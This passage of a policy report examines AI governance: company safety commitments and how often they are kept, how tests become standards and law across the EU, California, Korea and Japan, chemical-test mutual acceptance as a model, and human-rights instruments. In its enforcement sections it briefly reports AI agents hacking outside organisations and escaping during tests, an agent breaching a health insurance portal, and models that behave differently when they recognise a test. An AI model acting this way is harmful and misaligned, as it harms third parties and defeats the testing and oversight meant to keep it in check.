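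Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis, to watch for dangers to the world's financial system and coordinate the rules meant to prevent them. It brings finance ministries, central banks and regulators together, publishes recommendations, and has members review each other's progress, but it cannot fine a bank or overrule a government. Each year it also lists the banks whose failure would do the most harm worldwide, and national regulators then make those banks hold extra capital.

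The Financial Stability Board gets results without a treaty because its members already have legal power over banks. Most AI safety institutes have no such power over developers, so an AI board could recommend a safety requirement that few of its members could impose. Solomon described a body that tests models, while the Financial Stability Board leaves the inspection of individual banks to national supervisors. An AI board that closely followed the Financial Stability Board would review whether each country tests its developers' models properly. If it tested the models itself, it would need far more staff, and developers would have to agree to let an international body see unreleased products.

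Its membership could also be an obstacle. China belongs to the Financial Stability Board, and Carney has been talking to China about AI. He met President Xi Jinping on 17 November and called for coordinated oversight at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen the next day. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reported that Canada's account of the meeting recorded an agreement to strengthen cooperation but no mechanism or timetable. Carney had reportedly suggested ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents.

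Progress has been slow for something so urgent. On 23 September, Solomon said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). Ten weeks later, on 3 December, he was still telling reporters that governments needed to set up a board very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). But ten weeks is not long in diplomacy, and the Financial Stability Board grew out of a forum that had existed for ten years.

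### Do companies keep their promises?

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, including to test their models, protect them from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. In the most detailed study of company compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into a scoring rubric and searched for public evidence that each company had kept them.

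The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average there was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero and the other five averaging about 54%.

The study measured only what companies disclosed, so those zeros do not prove that 11 companies left their models unprotected. Companies have good reason not to publish security details that could help attackers. But a company could let an independent auditor check its security, then publish the auditor's overall conclusion. Wang and colleagues argued that companies making public promises should disclose how they keep them, in a form that others can verify.

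The Seoul commitments are easier to check, at least on the surface, because they came with a deadline. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that 12 companies had published such policies. All 12 were among the 20 Seoul signatories, a publication rate of 60%. Mistral AI, one of the eight signatories missing from METR's count, has since signed the Paris Declaration.

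The deadline does seem to have made a difference. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published their policies in the first half of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit, when they were due. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitments cannot explain those.

The 12 published policies scored only 8% to 35% when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The 65 criteria came from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. A company that adopted the best practices of all its rivals would have scored 52%. Few companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or said which capabilities would make them pause development.

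The researchers came from SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter risk management and chose a demanding standard. A score of 35% means that a policy falls far short of what the researchers would expect of a dangerous industry, not that the company broke 65% of its promises. Still, the missing thresholds are a problem even under the Seoul text, which required companies to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. Without a threshold, nobody can say when the promise to hold back a model applies.

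A company can also change its policy. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to hold back on its own if it could not guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Both had arguments for this, since one company that stops may achieve little if the others carry on, which is the prisoner's dilemma again, this time among companies. The Seoul commitments were supposed to help by getting everyone to promise at once, but they do not prevent a company from loosening its own policy.

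The consequences of an apparent breach are mild. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the usual document describing its safety tests, and published one some weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. No government penalised Google, and the commitments gave none the power to do so. The bad publicity may have made Google more careful, but publicity works only when somebody notices the breach, and a missing document is much easier to notice than a badly done test.

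### What the Hiroshima reports reveal

The Hiroshima reporting framework goes beyond publication by requiring companies to answer the same questions. The OECD analysed the first 20 responses in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). The respondents ranged from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to Japanese telecoms companies and much smaller organisations. Many described several ways of assessing risk, including having testers try to make a system misbehave. Tools for marking AI-generated content were mostly limited to the larger technology companies.

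These reports are useful for learning what good practice looks like, and a small developer can copy ideas from them. They are much weaker evidence of compliance, because the companies chose to take part, wrote their own answers and decided what to leave out, and the OECD did not audit them. Twenty volunteers are also a poor sample of AI developers, since companies with something to be proud of are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire.

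Repeated reports should be more informative than the first batch. If a company says one year that it tests every major model for cyber risks and omits that claim the next, journalists and regulators can ask why. They can also compare a company's answers with what comes out after an accident. The framework therefore has some value even without an auditor, provided that companies keep reporting and somebody reads the answers.

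### Do governments keep theirs?

The longest-running check on governments comes from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which selects commitments from each summit and scores every member on them. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The group averages the scores and converts the average to a percentage:

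compliance = (average score + 1) / 2 × 100%.

Suppose that five of eight members, counting the European Union, comply fully, two comply partly and one does nothing. The scores add up to 5 + 0 − 1 = 4, so the average is 0.5 and the result is 75%, although fewer than three-quarters of the members comply fully. If all eight complied only partly, the result would be 50%.

Across all subjects, the G7's long-run average compliance score is around three-quarters. This is weak evidence that summits change what governments do, because leaders tend to promise things they already plan to do, and vague promises are easy to keep. A G7 member that pledged to "promote trustworthy AI" could get full marks for a grant programme that its parliament had approved a year before.

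A specific, difficult promise is a better test of whether signatories do what they say. In May 2024, the day after the Seoul Declaration, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on identifying thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without adequate safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit in February 2025, but that summit adopted no thresholds. In September 2026, the Call for Control asked for an institution that would convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but did not define those thresholds. The Paris Declaration that November also set no shared limits.

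Governments have done better on technical work. The Seoul signatories said their institutes would cooperate on the science of safety, and the Network's members ran three joint exercises and wrote guidance. A common threshold is harder to agree on because it would oblige some government to restrict one of its own companies, which probably explains why governments have not kept that promise.

### Does a published policy prove changed conduct?

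A published policy is usually only weak evidence that a developer is careful, because careless developers can publish one too. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers are careful, and that 95% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones publish a policy. Out of 200 developers, 95 careful and 60 careless ones would publish. A developer with a policy would then have a 95/155, or about 61%, chance of being careful, compared with 50% for developers overall.

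Evidence that a company is careful is more convincing when it is harder for a careless company to produce. If 80 of 100 careful developers let an independent body inspect their work and publish the results, but only 10 of 100 careless ones dare to, the chance that a developer who does so is careful is 80/90, or about 89%.

OpenAI had the highest score in the White House study, published a safety policy before Seoul, and answered the Hiroshima questionnaire, but none of this prevented the Medicare breach. The documents would have given readers little warning of it, because they mostly described how the company handled models it planned to release. One incident does not show that OpenAI's policies were useless, and a company that had published less might have behaved worse or never reported the breach.

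Researchers would have better evidence if they compared companies' conduct before and after a promise, and compared companies that signed with similar ones that did not. They could look at how many days outside testers get with a model, how many staff work on safety, how often a company delays a release because of a test result, and how quickly it reports incidents. Companies hold most of this information and rarely publish it. The Paris signatories agreed to put "non-sensitive" findings in a shared repository, which would help with some of this if they count embarrassing findings as non-sensitive.

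## How does a shared test become a rule that companies must follow?

A test becomes a rule when a law or contract refers to it. Usually somebody first turns the test into written guidance, and a standards body then turns the guidance into a technical standard, which gives legislators a fixed text to cite. No test written by the institutes seems to have gone through all these steps by December 2026. But frontier developers already have legal duties in the European Union, South Korea and California, and a good test report can help them meet some of these.

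| Step | Who decides | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| American guidance (NIST AI 800-2) | NIST staff, after public comments | 60 days for comments on the first draft |
| The Network's guidance | Ten members, by agreement | Five months after their first list of agreed points |
| International standard | National standards bodies, with one vote each | Usually about three years |
| European standard for the AI Act | National standards bodies, with more votes for larger countries, then the European Commission | 41 months for the first one |
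| Law | A parliament | Under nine months for California's SB 53, over three years for the AI Act |
| Government purchasing | The agency that is buying | As long as it takes to write a contract |

### From guidance to a standard

NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests, including how to choose and run them and report the results. CAISI released a draft on 30 January 2026 and let anyone comment by email until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised the attempt to make tests easier to repeat and suggested changes. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders cannot easily tell whose advice it took.

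Nobody outside the American government had a vote on the draft, but the AI Security Institute acknowledged that the guidance the Network had finished by July built on it. Whoever writes first has a lot of influence, because editing a decent document is easier than starting again. The Network's text, NAAIMES (2026), leaves out how to interpret results, how to attack a model's safeguards and most of the special problems of testing agents, so a regulator could not get a pass mark from it.

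International standards go through a joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two organisations behind ISO/IEC 42001. Each country's national standards body casts one vote, so China has the same vote as Britain or the United States. Experts, many of them company employees, write the drafts. To pass the main ballot, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes from countries active in the committee, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it.

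Suppose 30 active countries and 10 others vote on a draft. If 22 of the active countries vote yes and 8 vote no, the draft has the two-thirds majority it needs. But if 4 of the other 10 countries also vote no, 12 of the 40 votes, or 30%, are against the draft, and it fails. A fairly small group of countries can therefore send a standard back for more work.

The European Union has its own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. In May 2023, the European Commission asked them for standards on "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category based on how AI is used rather than how powerful the model is. The Commission's *AI Act* gives software that sorts job applications or scores exams as examples. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still under development, according to the European Parliament's *AI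 Act* (2025), a guide its research service updated that month.

The Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models. If it requested one in January 2027 and the work took another 41 months, the standard would be ready in June 2030.

### How a law or contract uses a standard

The AI Act gives companies an incentive to follow European standards. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the European Union's official journal, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the legal duties the standard covers, which lawyers call a presumption of conformity. A company can use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough.

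For general-purpose models, developers can use a Code of Practice instead. Independent experts wrote it in less than ten months, with comments from about a thousand participants, and finished in July 2025. The Code gives developers a practical way to show compliance years earlier than a harmonised standard would, but it offers weaker legal protection. The European Parliament noted that only a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request for use with EU law, brings the presumption of conformity.

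California has a more direct way to make a shared test binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use national and international standards in it. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. If a company's framework says it will test its models according to NIST AI 800-2, which is voluntary American guidance, a Californian court can enforce that commitment. The company can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

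Governments can also require tests when they buy AI systems. Without a vote in parliament, a health ministry could refuse to buy a system unless the seller provides a test report in a certain format. Faveri and colleagues call this the "power of the purse", and NIST expected good evaluation practice to inform purchasing decisions. Purchasing rules work best on companies that want government contracts, and they don't protect the public from models that the government never buys.

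World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country that creates its own AI test after ISO has published one may therefore have to defend its choice.

### What developers must do now

| Place | Main rule | Duties or promises for frontier developers | Highest penalty |
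|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, in force for these models since August 2025 | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Manage risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the government | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |
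| Japan | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025 | Try to cooperate with government policy | None |
| United Kingdom | No law specifically for frontier developers | Voluntary tests by the AI Security Institute | None |
| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
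| United States (federal) | White House Accord of September 2026 | Promise to set up internal controls, outside audits and board reviews | None |

Penalties vary widely. A developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined $600 million in the European Union but about $20,000 in South Korea. The Korean fine is too small to change such a company's plans, although a public finding that it broke the law might still hurt its business there.

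#### The European Union

In 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some of the Act's rules but not its duties on frontier developers. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028, partly because standards were late. Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

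The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. Developers of the most powerful models must also notify the Commission when they know they are building one. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed the Code of Practice. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find its own way to show that it meets them.

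The Code is much more specific than the Act. It requires signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must let independent evaluators test a model before release, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must also send the AI Office a report on the model. Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

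The European Commission said it preferred to begin enforcement by talking with developers, and would turn to stronger measures if talks failed. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after getting its new powers, and asked developers of the most powerful models extra questions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the Commission can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers.

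The first hard case concerns agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations in the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews story, reported that the AI Office had asked for more information because the documents the companies volunteered were not enough. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a second-hand account in the Chinese business press, reported that by 5 December the Commission was planning to open formal investigations as early as that month.

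The AI Act applies mainly to models that a company has put on the European market, but these agents got out during tests. Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers such models. If it doesn't, the world's strictest law for frontier developers leaves out the internal models that caused some of the worst incidents of 2026.

#### California and the White House Accord

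SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and places most of its duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. European law is less clear about internal use.

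Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Medicare breach, which OpenAI delayed reporting, probably would not have counted, because most of the law's definitions of a critical incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Even if it had counted, the report would have gone to California, not Australia. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days.

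The federal government has no equivalent law. President Trump's June order on testing does not authorise mandatory licences or approvals for releasing a model, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The White House Accord that followed in September is also voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump described it as "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

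The Accord had no dates until officials met the six companies on 3 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
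| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Put basic internal standards for those controls into effect | End of January 2027 |
| Aim for a committee of independent board members to meet and check compliance | End of January 2027 |

These dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but none of them is a deadline for finishing the audit. A company could hire an auditor on New Year's Eve and hold its board meeting a month later, long before there was a serious audit to discuss. The promise about the board is also only to "aim" for a meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

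The Accord also does not define who is qualified to audit a frontier developer or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditing firm might even review safety controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour established auditors, but the criticism is correct. A technical standard could fill this gap.

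The Accord calls for companies to hire outside auditors, whereas California's SB 53 requires them only to disclose whether they used any. If the companies include their new auditors in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California could enforce part of the federal promise.

### One model in four places

Suppose that a Californian developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it in California, the European Union, Japan and South Korea. The training compute is 20 times the European threshold and twice the Californian one. South Korea's threshold is also 10^26, and the model meets the other conditions there. A model trained with a quarter of the compute, 5 × 10^25 operations, would face these frontier duties only in the European Union.

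The developer has signed the European Code of Practice. Before release, it hires an independent evaluator to test whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tries to escape human control. The evaluator writes one long report with the test settings, results, uncertainties and records of what the model did.

| Duty | Where it applies | Could the report satisfy it? |
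|---|---|---|
| Assess severe risks | EU, South Korea | Mostly |
| Get an independent evaluation | EU, through the Code | Yes, if the evaluator is qualified |
| Publish a summary of risk assessments | California | Mostly, after removing dangerous details |
| Assess risks from internal use | California | Only if the evaluator tested the internal version |
| Publish a safety framework | California | No |
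| Summarise the training data and adopt a copyright policy | EU | No |
| Report incidents | EU, California | No |
| Appoint a local representative | EU, South Korea | No |
| Label AI-generated content | EU, South Korea | No |
| Try to cooperate with government policy | Japan | It would help, but Japan does not require it |

The report is useful wherever a government wants to know what the model can do. It cannot replace documents about where the training data came from or who is responsible for safety inside the company, and it cannot describe accidents that happen after it is written. Simplifying companies' duties to provide this other information would require governments to agree on forms, definitions and deadlines, which has little to do with better testing.

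Even the rows marked "mostly" have gaps. The evaluator did not test for harmful manipulation, which the European Code requires. California's rules cover more extreme harm, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A cyber test might therefore be enough to show a serious risk under the European Code without settling whether the risk is "catastrophic" under California's rules.

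The three governments also need different versions, so even if the developer runs the expensive tests only once, its lawyers will have to write several documents. The AI Office can read confidential details, while California's summary is public and should not contain instructions for making a pathogen. The Korean ministry will want its own form, probably in Korean.

No agreement requires any of these governments to accept the evaluator's results. If the AI Office distrusts the report, it can ask for access to the model and test it again.

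### How chemical regulators accept each other's tests

Chemical regulators had the same problem, and mutual recognition solved much of it. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, set up in 1981, a government must accept a safety test from another participating country if the laboratory used an agreed method and followed agreed rules. More than 40 countries now take part, including OECD non-members India, Brazil and South Africa.

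Suppose that a company wants to sell a new pesticide in Germany, Japan and the United States, and needs to know how poisonous it is to fish:

1. It hires a laboratory in India, which uses the OECD's standard test. The laboratory exposes fish to different concentrations for 96 hours and estimates the concentration that kills half of them.
2. The laboratory follows the OECD's Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. It writes a plan before starting, keeps the raw data, and has staff who are not involved in the study check the work.
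3. Indian government inspectors visit the laboratory regularly and can audit individual studies.
4. Experts from other countries periodically check whether the Indian inspectors are doing their job.
5. Germany, Japan and the United States accept the data without repeating the test. Each then decides for itself whether to allow the pesticide.

The inspections guard against fraud. In the 1970s, American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which had tested many of the country's chemicals, had faked some of its results. Without inspections, a government that accepted foreign tests would have had to trust laboratories it had never seen.

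In 2019 the OECD estimated that its chemical safety work, which centres on this system, saved governments and companies about €309 million a year after costs. It also estimated that the system spared more than 30,000 laboratory animals a year. These figures are rough, because the OECD was assessing its own programme and nobody can observe how many tests countries would have repeated without it. But the saving is plausible, because testing one new pesticide can cost millions of euros.

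Under this system, countries share data but make their own decisions. Germany can ban a pesticide that the United States allows, even though both governments read the same fish study. The same arrangement would suit AI well, because governments disagree about how much risk to accept but have less reason to disagree about how often a model broke into a test computer.

AI evaluation does not yet meet most of the conditions that make the chemical system work.

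| Condition | Chemicals | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed methods | Around 150 detailed test guidelines | General guidance, with no agreed set of required tests |
| Different laboratories get similar results | Laboratories normally check this before the OECD adopts a method | Institutes have checked a few tests and found large differences |
| Rules for laboratories | Good Laboratory Practice | No shared equivalent for frontier evaluators |
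| Inspections | Government inspectors, whom other countries check | None for frontier evaluators |
| Duty to accept results | A binding OECD decision | None |
| A stable thing to test | The same chemical stays the same | Developers change models, safeguards and tools often |

Rules and inspections for evaluators are probably the easiest conditions to add. National bodies already use a general standard, ISO/IEC 17025, to check laboratories that test materials such as drinking water and steel. Governments could adapt it to AI and require evaluators to keep full logs, disclose who pays them and let inspectors rerun a sample of tests. The Network could compare the inspectors' work, though that would need funding.

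A pesticide has the same chemistry in Osaka as in Hamburg, but a developer can change an AI model's instructions, filters or tools overnight without changing its name. A test report would need to identify the exact version and settings, and the report would have to stop being valid after an important change. Some AI models also show signs of recognising a test and may behave differently during it, a problem that doesn't arise in chemical testing.

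For these reasons, a mutual acceptance system for all AI safety tests would be premature. A small agreement on one fairly well-understood test, such as a fixed set of hacking tasks, would be more realistic. Members could start by accepting each other's logs and raw scores, while keeping the right to repeat any test whose results looked wrong. The OECD's system for chemical safety tests also grew gradually. The OECD adopted its rules on inspecting laboratories in 1989, eight years after the original decision, and opened the system fully to non-members in 1997.

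### Slow committees and company influence

Critics of relying on standards bodies usually object that they are too slow for AI and that companies have too much control over them. There is good evidence that they are slow. Europe needed 41 months for one quality management standard, which is longer than most frontier models stay at the frontier. A late standard can also delay the law itself, as happened with the rules for high-risk systems. Companies that dislike a law therefore have a reason to drag out the work, although nobody has shown that they did so here.

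Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against lobbying, found that over half the members of the European committee writing the AI Act standards in early 2025 worked for companies or consultancies, and far fewer came from civil society. A small charity cannot easily pay someone to attend technical meetings for three years. Countries cast the formal votes, but the people who write the drafts decide what the countries vote on.

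Defenders of standards bodies reply that companies know how the systems work, and that a standard written without them might be impossible to follow. Governments also have some control. Since 2022, EU law has allowed only national standards bodies to make the main decisions on standards the Commission requests, and the Commission can refuse to give a weak standard legal effect. The AI Act also lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. A separate forum, which advises the Commission but does not vote on standards, recently elected one co-chair from civil society and one from a company (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

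The reply is convincing about the need for company experts but less convincing about speed, because the European Union postponed its rules instead of using the Commission's power to write specifications. Paying independent researchers and civil society groups to take part would reduce company influence but would not speed up the committees.

Governments could avoid much of the delay by using formal standards only for procedures that should change little from one model to the next, such as how to record a test, report uncertainty and disclose conflicts of interest. A standard for these could still be useful even if it took three years to write. The list of dangerous abilities to test for needs updating every few months, and the institutes are better placed to do that through guidance. A law could then require developers to follow the current guidance or explain why another method is at least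 as good. Parliaments would have to watch this arrangement closely, because it would let technical staff change what companies must do without a new vote.

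## How are human rights written into the rules?

Democracies have written human rights into AI rules mainly through a treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, and an EU law, the AI Act. Neither yet protects people in full. Too few states have ratified the treaty for it to take effect. The AI Act will require many public bodies to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's rights before using it, but only from December 2027. Both give governments a lot of freedom on security.

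Tests like those the institutes run can show that a model can break into a computer, but they can supply only part of the evidence on whether a system violates somebody's rights. That also depends on who uses the system, what they use it for, and whether the person affected can object.

### What the convention requires

The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires states to apply the human rights they already recognise to the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement. It creates no new rights. States can comply through new or existing laws, so a country with good equality and data protection laws may not have to change much.

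The convention sets out seven principles.

| Principle | What each state must do |
|---|---|
| Human dignity and autonomy | Have measures to respect both |
| Transparency and oversight | Require enough of both for the risk, including ways to identify AI-generated content |
| Accountability | Make sure somebody answers for harm to rights |
| Equality | Apply the ban on discrimination and work to overcome inequalities |
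| Privacy | Protect people's privacy and personal data |
| Reliability | Promote it "as appropriate" |
| Safe innovation | Allow supervised testing "as appropriate" |

The drafters deliberately kept the principles very general so that states could apply them flexibly as circumstances changed, according to a report accompanying the text (Council of Europe, 2024). The drawback is that two states could both claim to respect "dignity" while treating people quite differently.

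The duties on remedies are more practical. If a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must make sure that how it works and how it is used are documented. People affected must get enough information to contest a decision and be able to complain to an authority. They should also have safeguards such as human review. These duties have two thresholds: the effect on rights must be "significant", and the AI must have at least "substantially informed" the decision. Each state decides what those terms mean.

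States must also have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks to rights. These measures must account for how severe and how likely the harm is. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before first use and consider the views of people whose rights are at stake. States must consider whether they need to ban any uses of AI, but the convention itself doesn't ban any.

Enforcement is mostly domestic. Each state must have an independent body to oversee compliance and must report to the other parties within two years of joining. Governments settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and no international court hears individual complaints under the convention. People in Council of Europe countries can still go to the European Court of Human Rights if AI violates their rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights, usually after trying their national courts.

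### The choice over private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other private companies, each state must either apply the convention's principles and duties to them or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks.

The second option could be quite weak because the explanatory report allows the measures to include voluntary ones, so a government could try to meet a binding duty with a code of conduct. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had responded more firmly to the draft, saying that legal regulation was necessary. The drafters probably needed some flexibility to attract countries that regulate companies lightly, and they said they expected those countries' approaches to develop over time.

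When states sign or ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, they must declare whether they will apply its principles and duties to companies or take other measures. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, showed three declarations on 23 October 2026. Norway and the European Union chose to apply the principles and duties to companies, which the EU will do through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures.

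Research on unreleased systems is exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. That condition could matter for internal models like the one behind the Medicare breach, since an agent that gets into a health insurance portal could interfere with privacy.

### Who has joined?

The treaty had 21 signatories by late October 2026, but only the European Union had ratified it, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The signatories include Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, which signed under President Biden. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the European Union, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed. Albania was the latest to sign, in June.

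The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The European Union counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member state. Once these conditions are met, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If four more signatories, three of them member states, had ratified in December 2026, it would have come into force on 1 April 2027.

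Two years is not unusually slow for a treaty to enter into force. But until this one does, its duties on remedies and risk assessment are not binding, and signing without ratifying mainly obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

### HUDERIA, step by step

The Council of Europe has also adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Public bodies and companies can use it, but nobody has to, and states can meet their duties under the convention in other ways.

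Suppose that a welfare agency in an EU country receives 100,000 claims a year and buys an AI system that ranks them by how likely they are to contain fraud or a mistake. Inspectors check the top 5,000 and find something wrong with 1,000 of them. The other 4,000 claimants did nothing wrong. Following the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the agency would go through these steps, ideally before buying the system:

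1. **Scoping.** The agency writes down what the system is for, what data it uses, whom it could affect and how much humans are involved. It should also ask whether AI is the right solution. Checking claims at random might find fewer errors but treat people more equally.
2. **Risk factors.** It looks for conditions that make harm more likely in three areas: where it will apply the system, how the developer built it, and how staff will use it. Examples might be a history of discrimination in welfare, training data from biased inspections, and inspectors who have only five minutes per claim.
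3. **Mapping.** It lists the rights at stake and estimates the probability and severity of harm to each. Severity has three parts: how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether anyone can reverse it.
4. **Triage.** It uses these estimates to decide how thorough the rest of the assessment should be. A system that can leave families without income needs much more work than one that books appointments.
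5. **Consultation.** It talks to people who could be affected, such as claimants and welfare advisers, to find harms it missed and check its proposed solutions.
6. **Full assessment.** It examines the risks in more detail with what it has learned.
7. **Mitigation.** It plans how to prevent or reduce the harm and how people can get a remedy, then repeats the assessment as the system or its surroundings change.

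The first four steps make up HUDERIA's context-based risk analysis. An organisation can reorder the steps or use only some of them, which makes HUDERIA easy to adopt but also lets an agency skip an awkward consultation.

The mapping step shows that the harm depends on how the agency uses the system as well as on how accurate it is. If the agency stops payments as soon as the system flags a claim, 4,000 innocent claimants lose their income for a while. The agency can pay them back later, but it cannot undo an eviction. If it keeps paying until an inspector finds an error, the same claimants face some questions and perhaps a stressful wait. The model is equally accurate in both cases, so a test of the model alone would miss most of the difference.

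HUDERIA's practical tools came more than a year after the method. In February 2026 the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026) announced that its Committee of Ministers had "approved" the materials for the risk analysis. According to the Council's record of the formal decision, the ministers' deputies only "took note" of them. "Took note" suggests less enthusiasm, but the difference has little practical effect because the method isn't binding.

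### The AI Act's version

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. The requirement also applies to companies that use AI to score people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

The welfare agency's system would almost certainly be covered, because the Act classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The agency would have to describe:

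- how it will use the system;
- for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it could affect;
- what specific harm they could suffer;
- how humans will oversee it;
- what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

| | HUDERIA | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Binding from December 2027 |
| Who does the assessment | Any organisation that chooses to | The organisation using the system |
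| Asks whether AI is suitable at all | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Consulting affected people | A separate step | Encouraged but not required |
| Who sees the result | Up to the organisation | A national regulator; public bodies also publish a summary |

HUDERIA's questions are better, but those in Article 27 are more likely to be answered. An agency could use HUDERIA to carry out its assessment, then send the regulator the form that Article 27 requires. HUDERIA's designers intended this sort of compatibility.

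The main weakness of both is that the agency judges its own system. Under Article 27 it must notify the regulator of the results, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. An agency that has already spent millions on software will be tempted to find the risks acceptable. The Act's main list of fines also leaves out Article 27, so the penalty for a careless assessment depends on national law. Each country also decides how far it can fine its own public bodies.

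### Who can complain?

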